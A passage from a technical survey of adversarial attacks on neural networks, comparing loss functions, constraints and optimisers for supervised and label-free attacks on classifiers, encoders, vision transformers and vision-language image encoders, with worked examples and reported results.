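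This attack generalizes the formula of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. The loss can depend on other inputs and the network's outputs for them, rather than only on one input and its label. The output of f can be any vector, including but not limited to a set of class scores. The ball and the update rule are the same as in ordinary PGD.

L-PGD is narrower in one respect than Mądry and colleagues' inner maximisation, which allows any set S of perturbations and does not specify how the attacker searches it. L-PGD takes signed steps within an ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ2 version would need the ℓ2 step and projection, but the losses in the table would not change.

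### Is the general form trivial?

One could object that this unification has little content. The loss in L-PGD does not take a label as an argument, yet supervised PGD counts as a special case because π(x) supplies the label. Mathematically, π is an ordinary function of x, but somebody has to label the image before the attacker can use π, and the notation L(f, x, x̂) does not show whether anybody has. Labels can also enter through σ. The definition requires only that σ(x) differ from x, but an attacker who wants a cat to pass for a dog will choose σ(x) from pictures known to show dogs.

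The objection can go further, because almost anything can be a loss. Take any valid image x* in the ball, found by any method at all, and let

L(f, x, x̂) = −‖x̂ − x*‖₂².

The gradient with respect to x̂ is 2(x* − x̂), so every signed step moves each pixel value towards its value in x*. After enough steps of L-PGD, every pixel value is within α of its value in x*. This loss is differentiable and does not depend on f. Every adversarial example in the ball is therefore, to within α, the result of some loss-based attack. Calling an attack loss-based is informative only if the attacker could have written down the loss before knowing the adversarial example.

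With that restriction, the losses in the table distinguish the attacks. Each loss determines what the attacker needs besides the network. Supervised PGD needs a label, targeted U-PGD needs one more image, and untargeted U-PGD needs only the image under attack. The losses also make it easier to see which methods are similar. Alayrac and colleagues and Cemgil and colleagues worked with different kinds of model, but the attacks in their training methods differ mainly in the choice of d. A researcher can compare two such losses by running the same optimiser on both, as Croce and Hein did with cross-entropy and the margin loss.

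Separating the loss from the procedure also lets an attacker reuse improvements from one attack in another. Random restarts and Auto-PGD's rule for halving the step size use only the value of the loss and its gradient, so an attacker can use them unchanged when the loss is a divergence.

New attacks need only a new loss. An attacker could, for instance, maximise

d(f(x̂), f(x)) − d(f(x̂), f(σ(x))),

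which pushes the representation away from the clean image and towards another image at once. It is positive exactly when x̂ has a representation closer to that of σ(x) than to that of x. This makes it a label-free counterpart of the margin loss.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska use the general form mainly for adversarial training. They argue that earlier methods tended to depend on complicated losses that might work only for certain models. They propose three simpler choices: targeted U-PGD, untargeted U-PGD, and batch-wise L-PGD with the encoder's existing training loss.

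The general form does not show that any of these attacks finds a point near the maximum. Mądry and colleagues' evidence from 100,000 random starts is for cross-entropy on classifiers, and other losses can behave differently. If d is squared distance, the loss d(f(x̂), f(x)) in the table has its minimum at x̂ = x, so its gradient there is zero and L-BIM never leaves the starting point. Petrov and Kwiatkowska add the small shift η to avoid this.

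A low maximum also tells us less for an arbitrary loss than for cross-entropy, where it can rule out a change of class. A bound on another loss L limits only L itself, and the implications for a downstream task still have to be worked out.

### Different losses for attack and training

In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the attacker maximises the same loss that training minimises. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also describe adversarial training as a min-max problem, but they allow any of their attacks to carry out the inner step. If an encoder trains on a contrastive loss while the attacker maximises a distance between representations, the two have different objectives and the problem is no longer min-max.

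Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, give the more general problem that covers this case. Writing ℓ for the training loss and L for the attack loss, it is

minimise over θ: E[ℓ(θ, x + δ*(θ))], where δ*(θ) maximises L(θ, x + δ) over the ball.

This is bi-level optimisation, in which the solution of one problem is an input to another. It becomes the min-max problem when L = ℓ. If δ* is differentiable in θ, the chain rule gives the gradient of the training loss for one input as

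∇_θ ℓ(θ, x + δ*) + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ*).

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term, which treats δ* as a constant. The second term accounts for how the attacker's best perturbation changes with the weights. This term is zero when L = ℓ and Danskin's conditions hold. If the losses differ, δ* maximises L rather than ℓ, so a small change in δ* can raise or lower ℓ.

Leaving out the second term can reverse the direction of training. For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and the perturbation δ is a number between −1 and 1. The attack loss is −(δ − θ)², so the attacker's best choice is δ* = θ, and the training loss is (θ − 2δ)². At θ = 0.5 the training loss is 0.25. The ordinary update keeps δ fixed at 0.5, which gives a gradient of 2(0.5 − 1) = −1, so a step of size 0.1 raises θ to 0.6. The attacker then moves to δ = 0.6, and the loss rises to 0.36. With both terms,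 the gradient is +1, so a step of the same size lowers θ to 0.4, and the loss falls to 0.16 after the attacker moves to δ = 0.4.

The second term often vanishes for attacks in an ℓ∞ ball, even when the losses differ. If every entry of δ* is at its limit of +ε or −ε, a small change in θ usually leaves them unchanged, so dδ*/dθ is zero. The term matters when some entries lie inside the limits. When a change in θ makes an entry jump from one limit to the other, the derivative does not exist, and neither version of the update accounts for the jump.

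Zhang and colleagues point out that signed steps are hard to analyse for this reason. They replace the attack with a smoother one, derive its second term exactly, and include it in the update. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their network kept 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.87% for the same architecture trained on one-step attacks. Each training epoch took 61 seconds instead of 23. Because they changed both the attack and the update, the 3.3-point gain does not measure the effect of the second term alone.

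Adversarial training can still work when the attack and the training use different losses. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's encoders became much harder to attack after fine-tuning with U-PGD, although Danskin's theorem does not justify the update. Of their three attacks, batch-wise L-PGD on the encoder's own training loss is the closest to the original argument, because the attack and the training then use the same loss.

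### Minimum-norm attacks

Many attacks on classifiers do not fit the L-PGD form because they use a different objective, constraint, or search method.

PGD fixes a radius ε and looks for the highest loss within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) explains that a minimum-norm attack has the advantage of giving the classifier's accuracy at every radius in one run. The accuracy at radius ε is the fraction of images for which the smallest perturbation found is larger than ε. With PGD, an evaluator has to run the attack again for each ε.

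The minimum-norm problem is also harder. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) attribute this to its constraint. An attacker can enforce a ball or a range of valid pixel values by projection, because both limit δ directly. But whether the classifier is wrong depends on the network's output, and there is no simple way to project onto the set of misclassified images.

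Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid the difficulty by turning the condition into a penalty. For a target class t, they minimise

‖δ‖ + c·h(x + δ), with h(x̂) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x̂) − Z_t(x̂), 0),

where Z is the vector of logits and c is a positive constant. The penalty h is zero once no other class has a higher logit than t.

For a fixed c, this objective fits the general form. Its negative depends only on f, x, x̂ and the target class, and it is differentiable almost everywhere. The constraint does not fit as it stands, because the attack has no radius, though one could set ε = 1 so that the ball contains every valid image. The optimiser clearly differs. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjust w with Adam, a standard method for training networks. They also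 have to search for c, because the attack fails if c is too small and the perturbation is bigger than necessary if c is too large. When they compared penalties, they ran 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

That comparison covered seven versions of h and shows that the choice of loss matters for this kind of attack too. In their average case on MNIST, the logit version above and cross-entropy both succeeded on every image, but the mean ℓ2 distance was 3.47 with the logit version and 4.35 with cross-entropy.

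DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is further from L-PGD. Suppose that a classifier has two classes and a score s(x) whose sign decides between them. The attacker treats s as linear near the current image and moves straight to the point where the linear approximation is zero:

r = −s(x)·∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖₂².

If s(x) = 0.6 and the gradient is (3, 4), the step is (−0.072, −0.096), with length 0.12. The attacker repeats this until the class changes, and enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary.

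DeepFool differs from the general attack in all three parts. It aims for a score of zero instead of the highest possible loss, has no fixed radius, and takes steps whose length depends on the estimated distance to the boundary. This produces much smaller perturbations. On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average perturbation of 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images. DeepFool also needs a boundary between classes, which an encoder does not have. To find a minimum-norm perturbation for an encoder, an attacker would first have to decide how large a change in the representation counts as success.

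Rony and colleagues' attack, DDN, is closer to PGD. It takes gradient steps on cross-entropy and projects after each one, but the radius grows by a factor of 1 + γ if the classifier is still right and shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ if it is wrong. This removes the search for c, whose best value on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image. DDN took less than 10 minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet pictures, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours.

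DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to three other norms, including ℓ∞, in an attack called FMN. FMN uses the margin instead of cross-entropy. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the radius by estimating the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. The loss in both attacks would fit L-PGD, but the constraint does not, because the radius depends on the classifier's outputs during the attack. Both attacks also step along the gradient, scaled to a set length, instead of using its sign.

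Danskin's theorem does not apply directly to training on minimum-norm attacks, even though the attack and the training concern the same class boundary. The theorem requires the set of allowed perturbations to stay fixed as the weights θ change, but *MMA Training* (2018) notes that the perturbations that reach the boundary depend on θ.

### Searches without gradients and shared perturbations

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks by what the attacker knows. It lists FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack as white-box, and Square Attack and ZOO as black-box. Square Attack and PGD are in different groups, but they can share an objective and a constraint and need to differ only in the optimiser, which for Square Attack is random search.

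The same change could work for an encoder. An attacker who can send images to an encoder and read the representations, but cannot compute gradients, can still calculate d(f(x̂), f(x)) for any x̂ and keep the random changes that increase it. The loss would no longer have to be differentiable.

An attacker may also want a single perturbation that works on many images. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues) trains a generator network to produce one. The generator turns fixed random noise into a perturbation δ, which the attacker adds to every image. The training loss has a contrastive term that moves the representations of the altered images away from those of the originals, a term that changes the images' fine texture, and a term that keeps δ small. Zhou and colleagues also cut δ back to the norm limit after each update.

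The objective needs no labels and fits the general form because it is a loss over a batch. The norm limit also fits, but the attack adds the constraint that all images share the same δ, whereas batch-wise L-PGD gives each image its own. The optimiser also differs, since it adjusts the generator's weights and changes δ only indirectly. In a second version of the attack, the generator produces a visible patch that covers a small area of the image, so the norm ball is the wrong constraint.

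Zhou and colleagues tested the shared perturbation on 14 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, using eight combinations of attacker's data and downstream data. The attack's average success rate per encoder ranged from 61% to 88%. An attack that uses no labels can therefore be effective against encoders without being an instance of L-PGD.

### Two other unifications

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, unify attacks that have several goals at once. An attacker may want one perturbation to fool K models, to work on K images, or to survive K kinds of transformation such as rotation. Let Fᵢ(δ) be a loss that falls as the attacker gets closer to the i-th goal. Wang and colleagues solve

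minimise over δ, maximise over w: Σ wᵢFᵢ(δ) − (γ/2)‖w − 1/K‖₂²,

where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Without the last term, all the weight goes to the goal that the attacker is furthest from reaching. The last term pulls the weights towards equality, and a larger γ pulls harder.

Minimising the largest loss can give a different result from minimising the average when one goal is harder than the others. Suppose that an attack fools a model when the loss on that model is below 0.7. One perturbation gives losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on two models, and another gives 0.6 on both. The first has a lower average loss (0.5 against 0.6) but fools only one model. Minimising the larger of the two losses selects the second perturbation, which fools both. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report average improvements over PGD of 17.48%, 35.21% and 9.39%.

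Wang and colleagues' framework also covers training against several types of attack, with the weights shifting towards the strongest. Its attacks maximise over the weights of a fixed list of goals, whereas Mądry and colleagues maximise over perturbations. All the losses that Wang and colleagues use for attacks contain labels, but the formula doesn't require them. For example, each Fᵢ could be the negative of a divergence on a different encoder. The framework combines losses, while L-PGD leaves open what a single loss may be, so an attacker could use both together.

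In *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021) unify supervised and unsupervised attacks in a way that conflicts with Petrov and Kwiatkowska's approach. They measure the similarity of two images by mutual information, the amount of information one variable provides about another. They estimate it with a neural network that needs many samples, so they create samples from a single image, either by taking random combinations of its pixels or by using the outputs of the model's first layer.

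In their supervised attack, they look for the most similar image that the classifier gets wrong. In their unsupervised attack, they look for the least similar image whose training loss is no higher than that of the original. Take an autoencoder Φ, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The attacker solves

minimise I(x, x + δ) such that ‖x − Φ(x + δ)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − Φ(x)‖₂ − m,

where I is the estimated mutual information and m ≥ 0 is a margin. Both attacks also keep each entry of δ between −ε and ε, although setting ε = 1 removes this limit. As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, a penalty with weight c enforces the condition, but here c changes during the attack, growing while the condition fails.

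The same image can succeed as an attack under one approach and fail under the other. If Φ(x̂) = Φ(x), then x̂ meets Hsu and colleagues' condition with m = 0, and it is a good adversarial example if it differs enough from x. Under Petrov and Kwiatkowska's approach, with Φ as the network f, the divergence d(f(x̂), f(x)) is zero and the attack has failed completely. Petrov and Kwiatkowska assume that every image in the ball means the same as x, so they count a change in the output as an error. Hsu and colleagues look for images that differ a good deal from the original but for which the model gives the same output.

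They want such images mainly as extra training data, and report gains of up to 73.5% on unsupervised tasks after retraining with them. The disagreement is about which errors to look for, which the general form does not specify. With c fixed, an attacker could run L-PGD on −I(x, x̂) − c·d(f(x̂), f(x)) to look for images that differ from x but have nearly the same representation.

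## Attacks that maximise a distance between representations

Petrov and Kwiatkowska designed U-FGSM and U-PGD to attack encoders, using a divergence d as the loss. Each attack has a targeted and an untargeted version. The targeted version works much like a targeted attack on a classifier. The untargeted version has an extra difficulty because the gradient is zero at the clean image, where an attacker would naturally start.

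### Targeted attacks and feature matching

Let t be the image that the attacker wants to imitate. Targeted U-FGSM takes one step that lowers the distance to its representation:

x̂ = clip(x − α·sign(∇ₓd(f(x), f(t)))).

Targeted U-PGD starts at a random point in the ball and repeats

x̂ₖ₊₁ = clip(Π[x̂ₖ − α·sign(∇d(f(x̂ₖ), f(t)))]),

where the gradient is with respect to x̂ₖ. If d is squared ℓ2 distance, the gradient is 2Jᵀ(f(x̂ₖ) − f(t)), where J is the matrix of derivatives of each entry of the representation with respect to each pixel value. The difference f(x̂ₖ) − f(t) is large at the start, so the attack has a direction to follow from the first step.

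The objective is several years older than U-PGD. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and a guide image and solved

minimise ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_g)‖₂² such that ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ,

where φₖ(I) is the output of a classifier's k-th layer for the image I, I_s is the source and I_g is the guide. With φₖ as the encoder f and squared ℓ2 distance as d, this is the problem that targeted U-PGD tries to solve. The optimiser differs. Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a standard method that estimates curvature from successive gradients and can keep every variable within fixed limits.

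Sabour and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 10 of 255 brightness steps and attacked a late layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 random pairs of source and guide images. The classifier gave none of the altered images the source's class and gave 95% of them the guide's class, although the objective contains no label. On several other networks, between 97% and 100% of the altered images received the guide's class. Networks other than the one attacked misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class. This is to be expected, because the attack matches the guide only in the attacked network's representation.

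*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) replaced the optimiser with gradient steps on the same Euclidean loss. The attack has a one-step version, which uses a line search to choose the step length, and an iterative version. The target can be any vector, not only the representation of a real image. Targeted attacks on representations therefore had nearly their present form by 2016. U-PGD adds the random start, signed steps and a free choice of d.

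### The zero gradient at the clean image

Untargeted U-PGD goes up the gradient and uses the clean image as its reference:

x̂ₖ₊₁ = clip(Π[x̂ₖ + α·sign(∇d(f(x̂ₖ), f(x)))]).

A smooth divergence has its minimum at x̂ = x, where its gradient is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves. This happens to L-BIM on squared distance. Plain ℓ2 distance has no gradient at that point because it has a sharp corner there. Software returns either zero or an undefined value, and neither gives the attacker a direction to move in.

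Attacks with labels avoid the problem because the label brings in information from outside the network. Suppose that a classifier turns its logits into probabilities p(x̂), and that the attacker maximises the cross-entropy −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ(x̂) against some reference distribution q. The gradient with respect to the logits is

p(x̂) − q.

In a supervised attack, q has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For a clean output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with the first class correct, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so the attacker increases the loss by lowering the first logit and raising the others. An attacker without a label can use the clean output p(x) as q instead. The gradient is then p(x̂) − p(x), which is (0, 0, 0) at the start, when x̂ = x.

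With no first-order information, the attacker has to rely on curvature. Near x,

d(f(x + δ), f(x)) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of d with respect to δ at δ = 0. Changing the sign of δ leaves this expression the same, so a perturbation and its opposite are equally good as long as the approximation holds.

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) uses logistic regression as an example, which shows how much an attacker loses without the label. The model gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). Within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean output is approximately ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖₂², and the perturbations that reach it are εw/‖w‖₂ and −εw/‖w‖₂. A supervised attack uses one of these two, depending on the true class. An attacker without the label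 can find both but does not know which one leads to a mistake.

### Offsets, random starts and power iteration

U-FGSM gets its gradient by comparing x with a slightly shifted copy, x + η:

x̂ = clip(x + α·sign(∇ₓd(f(x), f(x + η)))).

Taken literally, this formula fails for the simplest encoders. If f(x) = Wx and d is the ℓ2 distance, then

d(f(x), f(x + η)) = ‖Wx − W(x + η)‖₂ = ‖Wη‖₂,

which does not depend on x, so its gradient is zero everywhere. For a nonlinear encoder the literal gradient is usually not zero, but it points towards inputs where the encoder reacts more strongly to the shift η. That is a different direction from the one that takes the representation away from f(x).

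The formula works if the attacker holds one of the two representations fixed. Take the encoder f(x) = x₁ + x₂, with squared distance and η = (0.002, −0.001). Holding f(x) fixed and differentiating at x + η gives the gradient 2(η₁ + η₂)·(1, 1) = (0.002, 0.002). The signed step raises both inputs by α and changes the output by 2α, the largest change possible when each input moves by at most α. The gradient gives this step even though η itself is a poor perturbation, since its two parts partly cancel. Holding f(x + η) fixed instead and differentiating at x reverses the gradient, so the step lowers both inputs by α and changes the output by the same amount.

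U-PGD uses its random start for the same purpose. At a random point in the ball, the representation already differs from that of x, and the gradient is generally not zero. The start also determines which side of x the attack searches, so restarts help when the two sides have maxima of different heights. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also describe an unsupervised version of BIM, which uses the shift η in the first iteration and no random start.

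Miyato and colleagues use the curvature explicitly. Their method, virtual adversarial training (VAT), trains a classifier to give similar outputs for x and for the nearby input that changes its output most. In an ℓ2 ball, the quadratic ½δᵀHδ is largest when δ has length ε and points along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction in which the output changes fastest. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, H has about 23 billion entries, so computing it is out of the question. Miyato and colleagues find the eigenvector by power iteration:

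1. Choose a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at x + ξv, where ξ is a small number. Because the gradient at x is zero, the result is approximately ξHv.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it v.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 if necessary, then return δ = εv.

Each round increases the component of v along the dominant eigenvector. For example, if H is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, starting at v = (0.6, 0.8) gives vᵀHv = 3.88. One round changes v to about (0.99, 0.15) and raises the value to 8.83, close to the maximum of 9. In high dimensions a random start is nearly perpendicular to the eigenvector, so one round may achieve less, but further rounds made little difference in Miyato and colleagues' experiments.

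With a single round, VAT is almost the same attack as U-FGSM. The attacker shifts x by η = ξv, holds the clean output fixed, computes one gradient and takes one full-sized step. VAT scales the gradient to a set length, which suits an ℓ2 ball, while U-FGSM takes its sign. VAT differs more from U-PGD. It refines its direction very close to x and then steps to the edge of the ball, so it relies on the quadratic approximation holding that far from x. U-PGD takes multiple steps through the ball and does not need the approximation.

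Miyato and colleagues checked that the direction of the perturbation matters by replacing the perturbation with a random one of the same length. They trained small networks on two artificial datasets, each with 16 training points embedded in 100 dimensions. Training with random perturbations gave clearly higher test errors than VAT. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a rough one-step attack was enough for that. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, wanted robustness in an ℓ∞ ball, and conclude from a comparison with an adapted VAT that this requires a stronger attack with many steps.

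### KL divergence

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

VAT uses KL divergence with the clean output as p and the perturbed output as q. Uesato and colleagues, whose work Petrov and Kwiatkowska cite under Alayrac's name, use the same loss in UAT-OT, their method for training robust classifiers on unlabelled images. They report that TRADES, which trains robust classifiers on labelled images, also uses it. Nguyen and colleagues add a KL term to the training loss of an encoder. A general encoder outputs a vector of arbitrary numbers, so an attacker must convert the representation into a distribution before using KL.

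The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the clean output is (0.99, 0.01) and the perturbed output is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.64 with the clean output first and 1.61 with the perturbed output first. The first order gives a large divergence when the perturbed output assigns too little probability to classes that were likely before, and the second when it assigns too much to classes that were unlikely. Petrov and Kwiatkowska write untargeted U-PGD as d(f(x̂), f(x)), so using KL as d puts the perturbed output first, which is the reverse of the order in VAT and UAT-OT. Close to x the order makes no difference, because both versions have the same Hessian there. VAT's power iteration would therefore find the same direction with either order, but U-PGD in a large ball may not.

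A random start can also send an attack that uses KL divergence in the wrong direction. Suppose a two-class classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image. If the random start raises this to 0.92, raising it further increases the divergence, so the attack makes the classifier more confident. At a probability of 0.999, the divergence from the clean output is 0.37, about the same as at 0.5, where the prediction is about to change.

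Uesato and colleagues give this as one of two likely reasons why maximising KL directly worked less well for them. The other is the zero gradient at x. They instead ran PGD with the model's top class on the clean image as the label, and kept KL in the training loss. Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe UAT-OT as U-PGD with KL divergence, which matches UAT-OT's formula, but the attack that Uesato and colleagues ran was ordinary supervised PGD with a label from the model. That attack needs a classifier, since an encoder has no top class to use as a label.

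### Wasserstein, ℓ2 and cosine distance

The encoder of a variational autoencoder specifies its normal distribution by a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for each entry of the representation, with independent entries. Cemgil and colleagues' attack maximises the Wasserstein distance between the clean and the perturbed distribution. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The usual version for normal distributions, the 2-Wasserstein distance, has a simple closed form when the entries are independent:

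W₂² = ‖μ(x̂) − μ(x)‖₂² + ‖s(x̂) − s(x)‖₂².

This is the squared ℓ2 distance between two vectors, each consisting of the means followed by the standard deviations. An existing implementation of U-PGD with squared ℓ2 distance therefore works unchanged once the network's outputs are converted to standard deviations.

KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance can rank the same perturbations differently. If a perturbation moves a mean from 0 to 1 without changing the standard deviation, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for any standard deviation. The KL divergence is 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but 50 if it is 0.1, because the two distributions then hardly overlap. An attack that maximises KL divergence therefore concentrates on the entries where the encoder's standard deviation is smallest, while one that maximises the Wasserstein distance favours the largest movement.

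For encoders with ordinary training, Petrov and Kwiatkowska run their attacks with ℓ2 distance. Squaring the distance doesn't change U-PGD's steps once x̂ differs from x, because the gradient of the square is a positive multiple of the gradient of the distance and so has the same signs. On all seven of these encoders, 50 steps of the untargeted attack at ε = 0.05 moved the representation of a typical image further than the distance between the representations of almost any two different images.

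Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, depends only on the angle between two representations. Moving a representation from (1, 0) to (3, 0) gives an ℓ2 distance of 2 and a cosine distance of 0, while moving it to (0, 1) instead gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.41 and a cosine distance of 1. An attacker who maximises ℓ2 distance prefers the first move, which would have no effect on a search engine that compares images by angle. Cosine distance is not a divergence in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's sense, because it can be zero for unequal representations. If the encoder scales every representation to length 1, cosine distance is zero only for equal representations. The squared ℓ2 distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance, so both give the same signed steps.

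In practice, an ℓ2 attack often also changes the angle between the clean and perturbed representations. On MOCOv2, their median cosine similarity was 0.15 after 50 steps.

### Radial attacks

Cosine distance has the same zero gradient at x as the other choices of d. Ghose, Gupta and colleagues, in *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks* (2023), deal with it by using a different loss for the first few steps. Writing z₀ for the representation of the clean image and zₖ for that of the current one, the attacker first maximises

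−‖zₖ‖₂,

and then switches to

−z₀·zₖ / (‖z₀‖₂‖zₖ‖₂),

the negative of the cosine similarity.

The reason for shrinking the representation is batch normalisation, a common network layer that rescales each internal value to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data. If a layer has m such values, their squares add up to m on average. When the values are also nearly independent, the sum is close to m for almost every image, so the representations lie near a sphere of radius √m. The point on this sphere least similar to z₀ is −z₀. The straight line between them passes through the inside of the sphere, so moving a representation along it from z₀ shortens the representation at first.

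Shrinking z₀ without turning it would leave the cosine similarity at 1 and its gradient at zero. The attack works because signed steps in pixel space usually turn a representation as well as shrink it. For example, if the encoder returns its input unchanged, a signed step of 0.1 takes (1, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.1), which shortens the vector and turns it by about 5 degrees. The second loss can then increase the angle.

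Ghose and colleagues give the attacker only about the first three quarters of the network's layers. At each step they compute the signs of the gradient for the last two of these layers and average them, so a pixel value moves only if both layers agree on the direction. They ran 40 steps on ImageNet classifiers. The results for ResNet-50, which classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly, are typical:

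| Attack | Uses the label? | Accuracy at ε = 0.03 | Accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no | 75.8% | 74.9% |
| Best earlier attack with a single loss | no | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Radial | no | 14.0% | 1.4% |
| FGSM | yes | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| PGD | yes | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The radial attack is stronger than FGSM only at the larger radius, and FGSM takes only one step. PGD is the fairer comparison. It is much stronger than the radial attack at both radii, though it also requires the label and the whole network.

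The evidence that batch normalisation causes the weakness is mixed. On ResNets built without it, the radial attack did no better than random noise, while FGSM and PGD worked as usual. But when Ghose and colleagues attacked the layer just before a normalisation layer in the standard ResNet-50, accuracy at ε = 0.03 was only slightly higher, at 17.3% instead of 14.0%. The attack also worked on vision transformers, which use a different kind of normalisation.

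### Attacking attention as well as the embedding

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector, or token, for each. In every layer an attention matrix A sets how much each token draws on each of the others: row r holds the weights that token r gives to all the tokens, and the weights add up to 1. Silva and colleagues attack these weights together with the final representation, which they call the embedding. In the notation used here, they maximise

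β‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₂ − Σ AᵣcÂᵣc,

where A and Â are the attention matrices in the last layer for the clean and the perturbed image. The sum runs over all pairs of patches and all of the layer's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism, with a scaling factor for the number of patches. At every step they reset β so that both terms have the same size. The paper prints the distance term as something to minimise, which would keep the embedding where it was, so its sign has to be reversed to agree with the paper's explanation.

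The attention term is a dot product between a token's clean and attacked attention weights, not a distance. Suppose the clean weights over three patches are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Their dot product with themselves is 0.54, and moving all the weight to the third patch lowers it to 0.1, the minimum. The clean image is therefore not an extreme point of this term, so the attacker normally has a gradient from the first step. The term also gives the attack a definite goal, which is to make each token attend to whatever it previously ignored.

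Silva and colleagues compared the two terms on several tasks, with ε = 2/255 for classification and 8/255 for the others:

| Task and measure | No attack | Embedding only | Attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, share of attacks that succeed | – | 97.9% | 86.4% | 98.4% |
| Captioning, similarity to human captions (CIDEr) | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Depth estimation, root mean square error | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
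| Segmentation, overlap with the correct regions | 0.45 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Moving the embedding does more damage to classification, which needs one summary of the whole image, while disturbing attention does more damage to tasks that depend on where objects are in the image. How well an attack works by maximising the distance between embeddings therefore depends on the downstream task.

An attacker who knows the task can still sometimes do better. An attack designed for depth estimation raised the error about twice as much as Silva and colleagues' attack did, to 2.74. An attack designed for segmentation had no advantage over theirs.

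### Steering towards a prototype

*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the image encoders of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them. The paper argues that an attack that only moves away from the clean representation tends to change a few features heavily and leave others intact, so the model may get an object's colour wrong but still count the objects correctly. PA-Attack therefore also moves the image's representation towards a target representation.

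To find one, they run 3,000 photographs through the encoder, sort the results into 20 clusters and average each cluster into a prototype. For each image under attack, they choose the prototype p with the lowest cosine similarity to the clean representation. They then maximise

(1/N) Σⱼ wⱼ[−cos(vⱼ, v̂ⱼ) + λ cos(v̂ⱼ, pⱼ)],

where vⱼ and v̂ⱼ are the clean and perturbed vectors for token j, pⱼ is the prototype's vector for the same position, and N is the number of tokens. (One of the paper's equations puts an extra minus sign in front, which contradicts its upward steps.) The weight wⱼ is larger for patches to which the encoder pays more attention. Mei and colleagues compute the weights on the clean image, run 50 steps from a random start, recompute the weights on the perturbed image, and run 100 more.

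With λ = 1, the value they use, the expression in brackets equals the cosine distance from the clean vector minus the cosine distance from the prototype. This is the label-free counterpart of the margin loss, with an average of many images in place of a single target. The prototype term generally has a non-zero gradient at x, so an attack using this loss could start at x instead of at a random point.

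Mei and colleagues found that at ε = 4/255 the attack reduced the scores of three vision-language models by an average of 75.1% across captioning, question answering and a test for object hallucination. The strongest earlier attack of this type, which only lowers the cosine similarity to the clean tokens, reduced them by 68.4%.

The prototype accounts for only part of this difference. In a test on one of the models with 100 steps and no attention weights, adding the prototype increased the reduction by 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The attack already reduced captioning scores by more than 90% without the prototype, so there was little left to gain on that task.

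Mei and colleagues also tried pulling the representation towards other targets. Over two captioning datasets and one question-answering dataset, the full attack reduced scores on average by 82.9% with the least similar prototype, 81.6% with the most similar prototype, and 81.8% with the average of all the photographs. The single most similar photograph gave only 61.4%, because the attack was pulling the representation back towards where it had started. A prototype averages over many photographs, so even the most similar one was far enough from the clean image to be a useful target.

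## Attacks that use other images in place of labels

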